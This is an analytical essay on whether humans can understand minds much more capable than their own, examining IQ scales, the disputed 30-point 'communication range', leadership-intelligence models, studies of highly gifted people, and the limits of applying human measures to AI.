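# Can humans understand minds far more capable than their own?

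## What it means to understand a more capable mind

Whether a mind can understand another far more capable than itself is a question for psychology, philosophy and computer science. As of December 2026 it is also a practical question, because AI systems now solve problems that defeated specialists. *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, an essay in the economics newsletter Noahpinion, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to help him understand an AI model's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, a problem that had been open for 87 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects future systems to be "much smarter and harder to understand", according to a post of his quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

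The stronger mind is whichever of two minds is more capable at a given task, and the weaker mind is the other. Either can be a person or a machine. The capability gap is the difference in their ability at that task.

### Five abilities

The word "understand" covers at least five abilities:

- following a result once someone has explained it
- grasping why the stronger mind chose it over the alternatives
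- predicting what the stronger mind will do next
- knowing what the stronger mind is aiming at
- judging whether the result is right

A patient about to have her gallbladder removed knows the aim of the operation, and with a diagram and ten minutes of the surgeon's time she can follow what happens in it. She cannot predict the surgeon's next movement, and if the surgeon switches from keyhole to open surgery halfway through, she will find out only when she wakes. The surgeon may then tell her that scar tissue hid the bile duct. She understands this explanation, but she cannot weigh the decision against the options the surgeon rejected, because she does not know what they were. She can only partly judge the result. She can tell whether the pain has gone, but because pain can go after a clumsy operation and a well-judged one can end badly, she cannot tell from this how well the surgeon operated.

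An experienced theatre nurse understands different things about the operation than the patient does. The nurse may hold out the right instrument before the surgeon asks for it, yet be unable to say why this patient needed that technique. The patient knows the aim of the operation because she and the surgeon agreed on it beforehand. If the surgeon's real reason for operating were the fee, she could watch a film of the whole procedure without discovering it.

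In mathematics, too, people can judge a result that they had failed to find. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a problem of Paul Erdős that had been unsolved for 60 years, and that leading mathematicians then verified the solution.

### What an IQ score measures

People who argue about the size of a capability gap usually borrow their numbers from intelligence testing, so it matters what those numbers are. IQ began as a ratio. Test makers tried each question on random samples of children of every age, to find the age at which about half the children could answer it. An examiner could then work out a child's mental age from the questions she got right, and compare it with her actual age:

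ratio IQ = 100 × (mental age ÷ actual age)

A six-year-old who performs like an average nine-year-old has a ratio IQ of 150. In *Use of the SB5 in the Assessment of High Abilities*, a bulletin from the publisher of the Stanford-Binet test, Ruf (2003) writes that the method's main defect is that mental growth comes in spurts and plateaus, so the same ratio does not represent the same ability at every age. The formula also doesn't make sense for adults, since a forty-year-old with a ratio IQ of 150 would have to perform like an average sixty-year-old, which would not show exceptional ability.

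Modern tests report a deviation IQ instead, and a deviation IQ is really a rank. The test maker gives the test to a large sample, ranks each person against others of the same age, and fits the ranks to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD) of 15. The SD is a measure of spread: about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the mean, between 85 and 115. If z is the number of SDs by which a person stands above or below the average of their age group, then

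deviation IQ = 100 + 15z

Each score therefore corresponds to a rarity.

| Deviation IQ | SDs above the mean | Share of age group at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 180 | 5.3 | 1 in 20 million |
| 200 | 6.7 | 1 in 76 billion |

The figures in the lower rows are calculated from the shape of the curve, not from counts of people. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) describes how the test publisher Pearson extended its Wechsler test for children so that composite scores could run to 210. Of the 2,200 children in the sample used to set the test's norms, 16 had reached 150 or more on any composite score. The researchers also rescored 108 highly gifted children on the longer scale, and the highest full-scale IQ in the group rose from 156 to 162. None of those children had a full-scale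 IQ in the top 48 points of the new scale.

Every test also has a ceiling, set by its hardest questions. A perfect score shows that a child's ability is at least at that ceiling, so two children with perfect scores may still differ greatly in ability. A test can offer very high scores and still have a low ceiling. Ruf gives the example of Form L-M, an older edition of the Stanford-Binet with a modified ratio score, which might not have hard enough questions for an exceptionally gifted child of ten or eleven.

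Old and new IQ scores differ more towards the top of the range. In the conversion table that Ruf reprints, a 145 on Form L-M corresponds to between 122 and 133 on the 2003 edition. Ruf points out in *More About IQ Scores* that scores in the 170s and 180s came from the old ratio tests, while current tests reach only about 150 for the very brightest.

Because a deviation IQ is a rank, equal differences in score need not be equal differences in ability. The gaps from 100 to 130 and from 130 to 160 are both two standard deviations wide, but one may represent a larger difference in ability than the other.

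### IQ numbers for machines

Neither formula for IQ gives meaning to the claim that a machine has an IQ of 3,000. As a deviation IQ, the number would place the machine 193 SDs above the human average, a rank that roughly one person in 10^8119 would hold. If all of the roughly eight billion people alive belonged to one age group, the highest-ranked of them would score around 195, so higher scores would not correspond to anyone's rank. As a ratio IQ, 3,000 would describe a ten-year-old who performs like an average 300-year-old, and no one lives that long.

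Multiples are also a poor way to describe how much more capable a mind is. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Meta's chief AI officer, who in November 2026 warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field." There may be good reasons for the warning, but the figure doesn't support it. Multiples only make sense for quantities that have a zero point and a fixed unit, such as length. IQ has neither, so a person who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as one who scores 70.

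Suppose, more modestly, that a language model sits an IQ test and gets 130. Even then it is unclear what anyone has measured. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare the exercise to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm: the device may show a number, but the arm has no pulse. Their argument starts from the way psychologists build tests. Psychologists assume that a person's score on each question depends on a hidden trait, and in the simplest version they write

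Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where Xᵢ is the score on question i, ξ is the trait, λᵢ is the strength with which the question reflects the trait, αᵢ is the question's baseline and εᵢ is noise. They estimate the baselines and strengths from human answers. To compare two groups on the test, they need what they call measurement invariance: test-takers with the same ξ must show the same spread of scores, whichever group they belong to. A language model might break this condition in ordinary ways. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) points to the quantity of practice material and old test papers available to such models, far more than a person could memorise. If a model gets a question right because it met something similar in training, its answer reflects a different thing from a child's answer to the same question.

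Sühr and colleagues use a personality questionnaire as their worked example, so they have not shown that IQ questions fail in this way. They argue that anyone who reads a machine's score as a human trait must first show that the test works the same way for machines and humans.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

Better tests would not remove the difficulty if there is no single thing for them to measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that there is not. They reject the "linear model", which ranks all minds, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and general intelligence as that capacity over a wide range of goals and environments. To turn general intelligence into a number, one would have to list the types of task, decide how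 much each counts, score a mind on each and combine the scores. But there are many possible goals and environments and no neutral way to sort or weight them, so two researchers could make equally reasonable choices and get very different results.

Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues built a test of intelligence around abstraction and prediction, hoping to avoid human-centred definitions. Nautilus reports that some newer language models did worse on the test than older ones, during the same months that new models were solving problem after problem in mathematics. Which models are more intelligent therefore depends on whether one judges them by this test or by their success in mathematics.

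Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the typical human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence". They expect AI to remain "strange intelligence", which is superhuman at some things, worse than people at others, and capable of startling errors even in a field where it otherwise excels. On their view, neither a bizarre mistake nor a high IQ score is enough to show whether a system has great general ability.

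The usual reply accepts that intelligence is not a single quantity. If Anyone Builds It's *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from the website of a book on the dangers of superintelligence, points out that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet there is an obvious gulf between people and chimpanzees. Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* adds that people took over the planet even though chimpanzees have better working memory. Uneven abilities therefore don't rule out a very large overall gap.

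*Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book, quotes a review in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to Bostrom's use of the chimpanzee comparison. Davis noted that brains grew much more in the long period before humans appeared than they did afterwards, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. This is a fair objection to the assumption that each gain in intelligence brings a matching gain in power, but it doesn't make the gap between chimpanzees and humans any smaller.

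The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A mind that beats another at every task comes out ahead however the tasks are weighted, so the comparison doesn't require a single scale. Common definitions of superintelligence already compare minds task by task. The petition that CBS News cites, for example, describes AI that outperforms all humans "on essentially all cognitive tasks". Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will get there, because they expect people to keep some advantages as long as its architecture differs from the brain's. This forecast is less secure than their argument against the single scale. The chimpanzee case also suggests that a lead on the tasks that matter most may be enough.

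Whether a weaker mind can understand a stronger one is a separate question from whether it can control it. Understanding depends more on the gap in ability at the particular task than on the overall gap. For example, a person may be very bad at finding a proof but quite good at checking one.

A mind can be hard to understand because it is different from ours, even if it is no more capable. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that people find it hard to make out what an octopus wants, though octopuses are not more intelligent than people. Their machine example is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures and can mislabel one completely after changes too small for the human eye to detect. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 showed that such programs respond consistently to image features that people cannot see, so errors that look senseless to a person have a regular cause.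 *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) makes the general point that another intelligence may differ from people in the distinctions by which it organises its knowledge, as well as in how much it knows. When people fail to understand a machine, then, they cannot assume that its greater ability is the reason. The reason may be these different distinctions, which could confuse a more intelligent person too.

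### Four answers

Writers on the subject have given four main answers. Grady Towers claimed in 1987 that genuine communication fails between people whose IQs differ by more than about 30 points. Some philosophers hold that humans cannot form the concepts needed to grasp certain truths. The physicist David Deutsch holds that people can in principle understand anything that can be explained. Others think full understanding is unnecessary, because a weaker mind can often predict what result a stronger one will reach, or check its work, without following its reasoning.

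## The claim that communication fails beyond 30 IQ points

The 30-point figure comes from a remark about leadership among schoolchildren by the psychologist Leta Hollingworth. She made it in a chapter on teaching very bright children, in her book about twelve children who scored above 180 on the old ratio scale, where 30 points are not equivalent to 30 points on a modern test. She writes that "observation of children suggests" that a leader must be more intelligent than the children being led, but not too much more. If the gap is more than about 30 IQ points, she says, leadership generally won't form or will break up. She allows for rare exceptions and says she can only mention the idea in passing. She doesn't say how many groups of children she had watched or how many leaders had failed.

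She had just described one of the exceptions, a boy of eleven with an IQ close to 180. He had moved up to a senior high school, where his classmates were about sixteen, and he ran for class president. A rival's supporter told the class that they didn't want a president in knee pants. The boy gestured at a portrait of George Washington and reminded them that the Father of their country had worn knee pants too. They elected him by a large majority.

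The gap between this boy and his classmates was probably at least twice the 30 IQ points that Hollingworth allowed, but they were much closer in ability than that suggests. On her ratio scale, an eleven-year-old with an IQ of 180 has a mental age of nearly twenty. That figure is rough, but he was clearly closer in ability to sixteen-year-olds than to other eleven-year-olds. Ratio IQs show how far apart two children are only if the children are the same age. Even then, 30 points represent a year and a half of mental growth at age five and three years at age ten, so a fixed 30-point limit would allow a different gap in mental age for each year of childhood.

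### From leadership to communication

The wider claim appeared in the journal of the Prometheus Society, a club for people with extremely high test scores. In *The Outsiders*, Towers (1987) tried to explain why some exceptionally gifted adults do badly in life. His opening example is William James Sidis, a prodigy who entered Harvard at eleven and later worked a series of menial jobs. Towers believed that the psychologist Lewis Terman's long study of gifted children linked high verbal ability to poor adjustment. Terman's figures did not explain the link, so Towers turned to Hollingworth for an explanation and credited her with the idea of a "communication range".

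He admits that she "does not state this explicitly" and that he is inferring it from her comments on leadership. He reasons that if leadership fails at a gap of 30 IQ points, there must be a limit beyond which "genuine communication between different levels of intelligence becomes impossible." On this view, people are intellectually isolated when nobody around them has an IQ within 30 points of their own.

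The passage Towers quotes in support differs from what Hollingworth wrote. Towers changes her "Observation of children suggests" to "Observation shows" without marking the change, so a tentative remark about children reads like an established finding. An ellipsis replaces her sentence about rare exceptions, and his readers don't learn about the boy who won the election. These may be copying errors, but both make the rule look firmer than it was.

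Towers's argument is better than his quotation. A child who can't explain a plan to other children won't lead them for long, so if leadership fails at a certain IQ gap, a failure of understanding is one plausible cause. Towers also saw that how well a person copes depends as much on the people around them as on their IQ. He describes gifted people who grew up among educated relatives, went to good colleges, made friends like themselves and are mostly content. Others came from families with no one like them and often went straight from school to work. In public they do what their jobs and friends expect, and in private they read or invent mathematics. His conclusion, "It's the isolation that does the damage, not the IQ itself," is sensible, though he gives no numbers for either group.

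His account of the people who fared worst fits this moral poorly. He says they often had at least one exceptionally gifted parent who was also badly maladjusted and treated the child as a performing animal. These children had someone of high ability at home, and by his own account the harm came from how that person treated them.

Even where isolation does cause the harm, the isolation need not come from a failure to communicate. Someone with a deviation IQ of 160 will seldom meet an equal, even if they talk easily with everyone else. Hollingworth herself attributed the loneliness of the brightest children she studied largely to a lack of like-minded company.

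The inference from failed leadership to failed communication is even weaker, because people reject leaders for many reasons besides not understanding them. Children may understand a classmate's plan for an elaborate game and still refuse to play because they would rather throw a ball. Two people can also communicate without the group consent that a leader needs, and one of them may be working hard to be clear.

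Taken literally, a 30-point limit would mean that a doctor with an IQ of 130 on a modern test could not genuinely communicate with anyone below 100, which is half of all patients. A doctor at 145 could not genuinely communicate with anyone below 115, or 84 per cent of patients. The limit would also make it hard to explain Hollingworth's own view that the best range for a child is about 125 to 155, since a child at 155 is 55 points above average. She thought such children got on well partly because schools and neighbourhoods gather similar people together, but also that they won the confidence of large numbers of their fellows.

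Towers could reply that "genuine" communication means conversation between equals, with shared interests and no need to simplify. It is reasonable to want that from a friend, and a large gap in ability may well make it rarer. But the claim would then be about companionship, which understanding doesn't require. A patient can follow a surgeon's explanation even if the surgeon wouldn't want the patient as a friend.

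### The rebuttal, and what it leaves standing

Thirty years later the range was circulating online under Hollingworth's name. *The Myth of The 30 IQ Point "Communication Range"* (Neuroskeptic, 2017), a post on Discover magazine's website, quotes a Quora answer that puts the limit at two standard deviations in either direction. Beyond that, according to the answer, the more intelligent person looks like "an incomprehensible nerd" and the less intelligent one like a dullard. Switching to standard deviations added another error, because Hollingworth's points were ratio IQ points.

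The blogger Neuroskeptic traced the idea back to Towers and found no data behind it at any stage. Hollingworth never used the term. She offered her remark about leadership as an observation, and Towers, who was not a psychologist, made "a significant logical leap" from it in a journal without peer review. Neuroskeptic accepts that differences in mental capacity can make communication hard, but it seems doubtful that communication always fails at one particular IQ gap.

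This is right about the number, but Hollingworth did write about failures of understanding. A reader could conclude otherwise from Neuroskeptic's remark that she never "explicitly discussed such an idea". She says that children with IQs of 170 and above are "too intelligent to be understood by the general run of persons" they meet. She writes of a six-year-old with an IQ of 187 and his playmates, "Literally, they could not understand each other." He used words they did not know and wanted long, organised games with a distant goal.

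Neither passage supports a limit at 30 points. A child with an IQ of 170 is 70 points above the average, and the six-year-old was 87 points above it. Part of his trouble was vocabulary, which other children can learn. Hollingworth also thought that the difficulties eased as children grew up and found companions who suited them.

Later research has barely tested her rule about leadership. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a systematic review, reports a weak but fairly steady correlation of about 0.20 between intelligence and leadership in the general population. It found very few studies of leadership in gifted people. Because the correlation measures only the overall trend, it could hide a reversal at the top of the intelligence range.

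### How a leader could be too intelligent

Simonton had published a more careful version of the idea in 1985, as a theory of how intelligence affects a person's influence over a group. The theory consists of four models, each adding an assumption to the one before. Simonton summarises it in *Select Publication Abstracts*, a list on his university website. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) explains the assumptions in detail before testing the theory on managers.

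Suppose intelligence in a group follows a bell curve. Let z be how many SDs a would-be leader is above the group's average, and let F(z) be the share of the group below that level. The 1985 models use an SD of 16 points, so in a group with an average IQ of 100, a leader with z = 1 has an IQ of 116.

In the first model, people accept the influence of anyone more intelligent than they are, because that person will be better at solving their problems:

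influence = F(z)

A leader with an IQ of 100 is more intelligent than 50 per cent of the group. That share rises to 84 per cent at an IQ of 116 and 98 per cent at 132. More intelligence always helps, but it helps very little beyond an IQ of about 120.

The second model adds comprehension. It assumes that a follower can understand a leader who is up to 1 SD more intelligent, and no further. The leader can then influence only the people in a band 1 SD wide, just below the leader's own level:

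influence = F(z) − F(z − 1)

Members more intelligent than the leader presumably understand the leader too, but they do not count as followers. The band of followers includes the most people when it is centred on the average, from half an SD below to half an SD above. The best position for a leader is therefore at the top of that band, at z = 0.5 (an IQ of 108), with 38 per cent of the group as followers.

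The third model adds critics. Anyone more intelligent than the leader can find fault with the leader's ideas, and they make up a share of 1 − F(z). Subtracting them gives

influence = [F(z) − F(z − 1)] − [1 − F(z)] = 2F(z) − F(z − 1) − 1

At the peak of this curve the slope is zero. The slope of F at any point is the height of the bell curve there, which is proportional to e^(−z²/2), so the peak lies where

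2e^(−z²/2) = e^(−(z − 1)²/2)

Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

ln 2 = z²/2 − (z − 1)²/2 = z − 0.5

z = 0.5 + ln 2 ≈ 1.19

This is an IQ of 119 in an average group. The table shows how the two shares change as the leader becomes more intelligent.

| Leader's IQ | SDs above group average | Followers who understand | Critics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 34% | 50% | −16 |
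| 108 | 0.5 | 38% | 31% | 7 |
| 116 | 1 | 34% | 16% | 18 |
| 119 | 1.19 | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 132 | 2 | 14% | 2% | 11 |
| 148 | 3 | 2% | 0.1% | 2 |

The model's ideal leader has an IQ of 119. About 58 per cent of the group are more than 1 SD below that and, by assumption, cannot understand the leader. An IQ of 119 is the optimum only because so few people are left to criticise the leader.

The fourth model moves the peak up or down with the group's average. If the members average 110, the best leader has an IQ of about 129. Simonton puts the ideal gap between leader and followers at 8 to 20 points, depending on the version of the model. The gap is smaller in groups that mainly want emotional support and larger in groups that mainly want a job done.

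This theory can't serve as evidence for a limit on understanding, because it assumes a limit of 1 SD and then predicts what would follow for leaders. It also assumes that leaders never simplify. Antonakis and colleagues defend this second assumption by arguing that simplified talk may seem condescending to less intelligent listeners and unsophisticated to everyone else. Good teachers, however, regularly simplify without sounding condescending. Antonakis and colleagues concede that if leaders did simplify, and everyone accepted the result, comprehension would stop mattering and the first model would apply.

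The position of the peak also reveals very little about where understanding stops. If followers can understand a leader up to c SDs above them, instead of 1, the same derivation puts the peak at

z = c/2 + (ln 2)/c

The ideal IQ for a leader is 119 if c = 1 (a limit of 16 points) and between 121 and 122 if c = 2 (32 points, roughly the range that Towers proposed). Doubling the limit moves the ideal IQ by only two to three points because it lets more followers understand a very intelligent leader, but also lets more understand a moderately intelligent one. It would therefore be hard to tell the two limits apart, even with an exact measurement of the ideal IQ.

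### The test on managers

Antonakis and colleagues studied 379 mid-level managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. About 2,900 subordinates, peers and bosses rated the managers' behavior in a questionnaire, for instance whether they inspired people, set a strategy or helped others reach their goals. The researchers could not give the Wonderlic, a 12-minute intelligence test, on every occasion, and had complete data for only 171 managers, whose average IQ was about 111.

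To predict the best IQ for a manager, the researchers needed the average IQ of the staff. They used 106, from the test publisher's norms for clerical workers, rather than measuring it. They then added 18 points, which is 1.2 SDs on a scale with an SD of 15, and so predicted a peak at about 124.

Ratings rose and then fell as the managers' IQs increased. This curve was statistically significant for eight of the ten kinds of effective leadership on the questionnaire, though one of the eight met only a looser threshold than usual. The eight curves peaked at IQs between 117 and 122, with an average of 120. Ratings of poor leadership, such as avoiding decisions, showed no clear relation to IQ, although the researchers had expected them to be lowest near 124.

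The paper gives no confidence interval for the peak, but the slopes it reports roughly indicate the uncertainty. Averaged over the eight scales, ratings were still rising significantly at an IQ of 111. At 124 they were falling, with borderline significance at the usual 5 per cent level, and by 128 the fall was clearly significant. The peak therefore probably lies between 111 and 124. A joint test of all eight scales found no significant difference between the observed peaks and the predicted 124.

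Antonakis and colleagues suggest that the staff's average IQ may have been 102 instead of 106, or that the managers' jobs called for more emotional support than expected, which would lower the ideal IQ to as little as 115. Either is possible, but if the theory can accommodate peaks anywhere from 115 to 124, finding one at 120 is a weak test of it.

The falling ratings also don't show that leadership broke down. The fitted curve is a parabola, so a manager with an IQ of 136, 30 points above the staff's assumed average, gets the same predicted rating as a manager at 104. One manager in the sample had a score equivalent to 146, 40 points above that average, and still held the job. This is evidence against a 30-point barrier between adults, but it doesn't refute Hollingworth's rule about the playground, because children choose whom to follow, while companies appoint their managers.

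Nobody asked the raters whether they understood their managers. A very intelligent manager might get lower marks for being hard to follow, or for seeming aloof or impatient in meetings. If poor comprehension were the cause, the raters furthest below the manager in ability should have given the lowest marks. The study could not show whether they did, because it had no test scores for the raters and averaged their answers for each manager.

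The way people become managers may also explain some of the decline. A firm might promote one person for technical brilliance despite poor social skills, and another of ordinary intelligence because people like working for them. Among those promoted, higher intelligence would then go with weaker social skills, even if the two were unrelated in the general population. Antonakis and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting for personality, and none of the companies reported selecting people by IQ score. But a firm can reward intelligence without testing for it, and a personality questionnaire will not measure everything that makes a manager good with people.

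Some accounts of the study go well beyond its data. University of Lausanne's *The leadership IQ dilemma* calls the results "a resounding endorsement" of the idea that the best IQ for a leader depends on circumstances, including the ability of the group. To show that, the researchers would have had to compare groups of different average ability, but they assumed the same average for everyone. In an interview with EHS Today, a trade magazine, Antonakis suggested that firms could screen candidates for the right IQ "fit" after accounting for the followers' average. The study covered 171 managers and did not test their followers, so it is weak evidence for rejecting a candidate.

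Antonakis and colleagues distinguish looking like a good leader from being one. They cite earlier work on US presidents in which estimated intelligence correlated at 0.55 with historians' ratings of performance, although the most brilliant presidents had entered office with the narrowest margins of victory. They also note that people in the top 1 per cent of intelligence are over-represented among the heads of Fortune 500 companies. On a modern test, the top 1 per cent starts at an IQ of about 135, which is 29 points above the figure they assumed for clerical staff. A chief executive probably spends little time explaining things to clerks and relies on the managers in between to do so.

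If high intelligence regularly cut people off from those around them, that isolation should also show up in how their lives turn out. Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, looked for such an effect in four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Higher ability measured in youth went with better results later in most areas of work, education, health and social life. They found no level beyond which more ability stopped helping or did harm. Curves fit the data barely better than straight lines, and most of the bends that appeared did not recur across studies.

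These measured how people's lives went, so they don't contradict the finding that staff rate some very intelligent managers lower. But they make it unlikely that an IQ of about 130 leaves people unable to deal with the average person, since a sample of that size should include about 1,100 people at or above that level. Only about 65 of them would score 145 or more, which is too few to conclude much about the children Hollingworth described.

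## Do people of very different ability fail to understand one another?

Researchers have to search for people who score as high as the children in Hollingworth's book to find enough of them to study. Lewis Terman, the Stanford psychologist whose figures Towers had set out to explain, began searching in 1921. His assistants looked for children in the top 1 per cent among about 250,000 Californian pupils, and the study eventually enrolled 1,528.

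Terman and Oden (1947) describe in *The Gifted Child Grows Up* how the group was doing in 1940, at an average age of just under 30. They rated each person's adjustment from interviews and relatives' reports, and gave many of the group a hard verbal test called Concept Mastery. The less well adjusted scored higher on the test.

| Adjustment in 1940 | Men's average score | Women's average score |
|---|---|---|
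| Satisfactory | 95.2 (407 men) | 92.4 (344 women) |
| Some maladjustment | 108.0 (91 men) | 98.6 (59 women) |
| Serious maladjustment | 119.5 (18 men) | 108.6 (17 women) |

The gap between the top and bottom rows for men is about 0.8 SDs, which is large, although the bottom row includes only 18 men. The same people's childhood IQs hardly differed. Men with satisfactory adjustment had averaged 150.1 as children and men with serious maladjustment 152.3, a difference that chance could easily produce. If high intelligence had cut these people off from others since childhood, their childhood scores should differ more clearly. The adult test depends heavily on vocabulary and general knowledge, so unhappy people may have scored higher because they had read more, though Terman and Oden did not test this.

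They acknowledged the pattern but added that many of the most successful men had also scored high. Towers complained that this answered a different question, and he was right, since a successful man can be miserable. Using scores from another round of testing in 1950–52, he calculated the share of men with some or serious maladjustment at six levels of verbal ability. The share was 13 per cent at the lowest level and 45 per cent at the highest.

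That trend is real, but it is weak evidence of a limit. The share of maladjusted men rises almost steadily from one level to the next (13, 18, 25, 31, 38 and 45 per cent), with no jump. Even this steadiness means little, because Towers had only an average and a spread for each group. His percentages closely match those produced by assuming that each group's scores follow a bell curve, a method that would smooth over any jump. By the same calculation, the highest level contained about 50 men, of whom about 23 were maladjusted and only about 7 seriously so.

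Towers was most alarmed that maladjustment had risen since 1940, from 21 to 29 per cent of the men and from 18 to 33 per cent of the women. The rating rules may explain part of the rise. Anyone who had ever had a nervous breakdown stayed in the serious category, even after a full recovery. When Terman and Oden updated the ratings in 1945, a person's rating could get worse but not better. They also found that 1.37 per cent of the group had entered hospital with a mental disorder by 1945, compared with an expected 1.43 per cent for the general population at a similar age.

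### The highest scorers in Terman's group

The people with the highest childhood IQs provide a better test of Towers's idea. Terman and Oden had 81 living subjects who had scored 170 or more as children, with an average of about 178. That put them about 25 points above the rest of the gifted group and much further above everyone else.

In 1922 their social adjustment looked similar to that of the whole group. By 1928, when many of them were in their middle teens, it looked worse. Satisfactory ratings went to 84.5 per cent of the boys, against 92.5 per cent of all the gifted boys, and to 78.5 per cent of the girls, against 95.5 per cent of all the gifted girls. By 1940 the men had recovered, with about 83 per cent satisfactorily adjusted, slightly more than in the whole group. The women were still behind, at 66 per cent against 82, although Terman and Oden warn that this gap is based on only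 11 maladjusted women.

So adolescence may have been difficult, and the difficulty perhaps lasted longer for women. The men's recovery is a problem for Towers's argument, because they had grown up and could choose their company, but their IQs were still as far from the average as ever.

All of these ratings measure adjustment. Terman and Oden offer only one anecdote about understanding itself, about a boy of seven with a mental age of thirteen whose favourite reading was Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*. Much of his vocabulary meant nothing to other boys of seven, and "it was almost as though he spoke a different language." He had a lot of trouble with other children but seemed to have got over it within ten years. Hollingworth's six-year-old with an IQ of 187 also used words that other children didn't understand.

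Marriage provides some indirect evidence from adults. The gifted men whom Terman and Oden rated for adjustment averaged about 98 on the Concept Mastery test, while the wives of gifted men averaged 59, a difference of about 1.25 standard deviations of the men's scores. Women with childhood IQs of 170 or more had married men closer to their own level. Their husbands averaged 99, compared with 64 for the husbands of all the gifted women. The highest scorers did slightly better than the whole group on a test of marital happiness, though the difference could be chance. A large gap in verbal ability evidently did not prevent people from marrying, but nobody tested whether the husbands and wives could follow each other's thinking.

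### Later follow-ups

In 1984 the psychologist David Feldman used Terman's files to compare the 26 people who had scored above 180 with 26 others drawn at random from the same study. *Correlational findings*, from the World Database of Happiness, reports that 74 per cent of men in the higher-scoring group were satisfied, against 68 per cent in the comparison group. Among women the shares were 57 and 64 per cent, but the 57 per cent covers only women who had worked. The groups are so small that each difference amounts to fewer than two people.

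Feldman's abstract concludes that the extra IQ points "made little difference". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel read the whole article and thought the findings were much more equivocal. In a mailing-list post, *Re: A study comparing 150 IQ+ persons to 180 IQ+ persons*, Goertzel (2006) suggests that the test may be at fault, because IQ tests mostly measure how fast someone solves moderately hard problems, and very hard problems may call for something else. If so, people at 150 and 180 may be closer in ability than their scores imply, and comparing them reveals little about large gaps. Feldman's subjects were also all gifted, so comparing them with one another cannot show how they got on with ordinary people.

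Later researchers partly solved the problem of easy tests by giving children a test meant for much older students. An American project found 320 children who, before the age of 13, had scored at least 700 in mathematics or 630 on the verbal section of the SAT, a college entrance test. These scores put them in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning. The researchers followed them for nearly three decades, and by age 38 many held senior positions in business, medicine, law, universities and engineering.

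A rank of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to a deviation IQ of about 156, so Towers's rule would cut these people off from anyone with an IQ below 126, about 96 per cent of the population. However, the project recorded only these people's achievements, not what their patients or clients had understood.

The best support for Hollingworth's worries comes from the education researcher Miraca Gross, who followed 60 children in Australia with IQs of 160 or more for about twenty years. Thirty-three spent their school years with children their own age, and 17 skipped enough grades to finish school at least three years early. The 17 who finished early generally made friends and kept them, but many of the 33 who stayed with their age group found friendship difficult, and some still did as adults.

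This fits what mental ages predict. A seven-year-old with a ratio IQ of 170 has a mental age of about twelve, so moving to a class of ten-year-olds shrinks the gap with classmates from five years to two. But parents and schools decided who skipped grades, and they may have picked children who already got on well with others. Gross's evidence also concerns friendship rather than understanding. A classmate who would rather talk about football may understand perfectly well a boy who wants to talk about Gibbon.

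Highly intelligent adults do not seem to be more isolated than other adults. In 2022 Camille Williams and colleagues used UK Biobank, a large British health database, to compare about 16,000 people who had scored at least two standard deviations above the average on its cognitive tests with about 236,000 who had scored within two standard deviations of it. The high scorers had less anxiety and post-traumatic stress, and were less socially isolated. Volunteers for a health study tend to be healthier and better off than most people, and people can see their friends often and still misunderstand them. Still, if a gap of two standard deviations, or 30 IQ points, made communication impossible, the high scorers should have been more isolated than the rest.

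### Pairs who must agree on an answer

A follow-up study can record how people's lives went, but to see how a capability gap affects an exchange between two people, a researcher has to create the gap and watch the exchange. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) did this with eyesight in *Optimally interacting minds*. Two people in the same room saw two displays of six striped patches arranged in a circle, each for less than a tenth of a second. In one display, one patch had slightly more contrast than the others. Each person privately chose which display they thought contained that patch. When they disagreed, they talked until they had a joint answer.

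A person's sensitivity, s, measures how small a difference in contrast they can reliably detect. The researchers wanted to know how the pair's sensitivity depends on each partner's. That relationship depends on what the partners manage to tell each other.

Suppose the true difference in contrast is d. Each person perceives d plus some random error, and σ is the SD of that error, so a smaller σ means a higher sensitivity. Bahrami and colleagues proposed that people communicate only their confidence, which they defined as the perceived difference divided by σ. The pair then adds the two confidences and chooses whichever display the total favours. On average the total is

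d/σ₁ + d/σ₂

Dividing by σ gives each person's confidence an SD of 1, so the total has an SD of √2. The pair's sensitivity is the average signal relative to this noise. Since s is proportional to 1/σ,

s(pair) = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

If person 1 is the stronger, the pair does better than person 1 alone only when

(s₁ + s₂)/√2 > s₁

s₂/s₁ > √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41

If the stronger partner has a sensitivity of 1.0 and the weaker partner has 0.5, the pair reaches 1.5/√2 = 1.06, so discussion helps slightly. If the weaker partner has only 0.3, the pair reaches 1.3/√2 = 0.92, and the stronger partner would have done better alone.

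The loss arises because confidence combines how strong an impression was with how reliable the observer is. "Fairly sure" can mean a faint impression from someone with sharp eyes, or a strong impression from someone whose eyes often mislead them. If partners could report the two separately, they could give each impression its proper weight. The pair's sensitivity would then be √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are the partners' individual sensitivities, which is never lower than the stronger partner's own.

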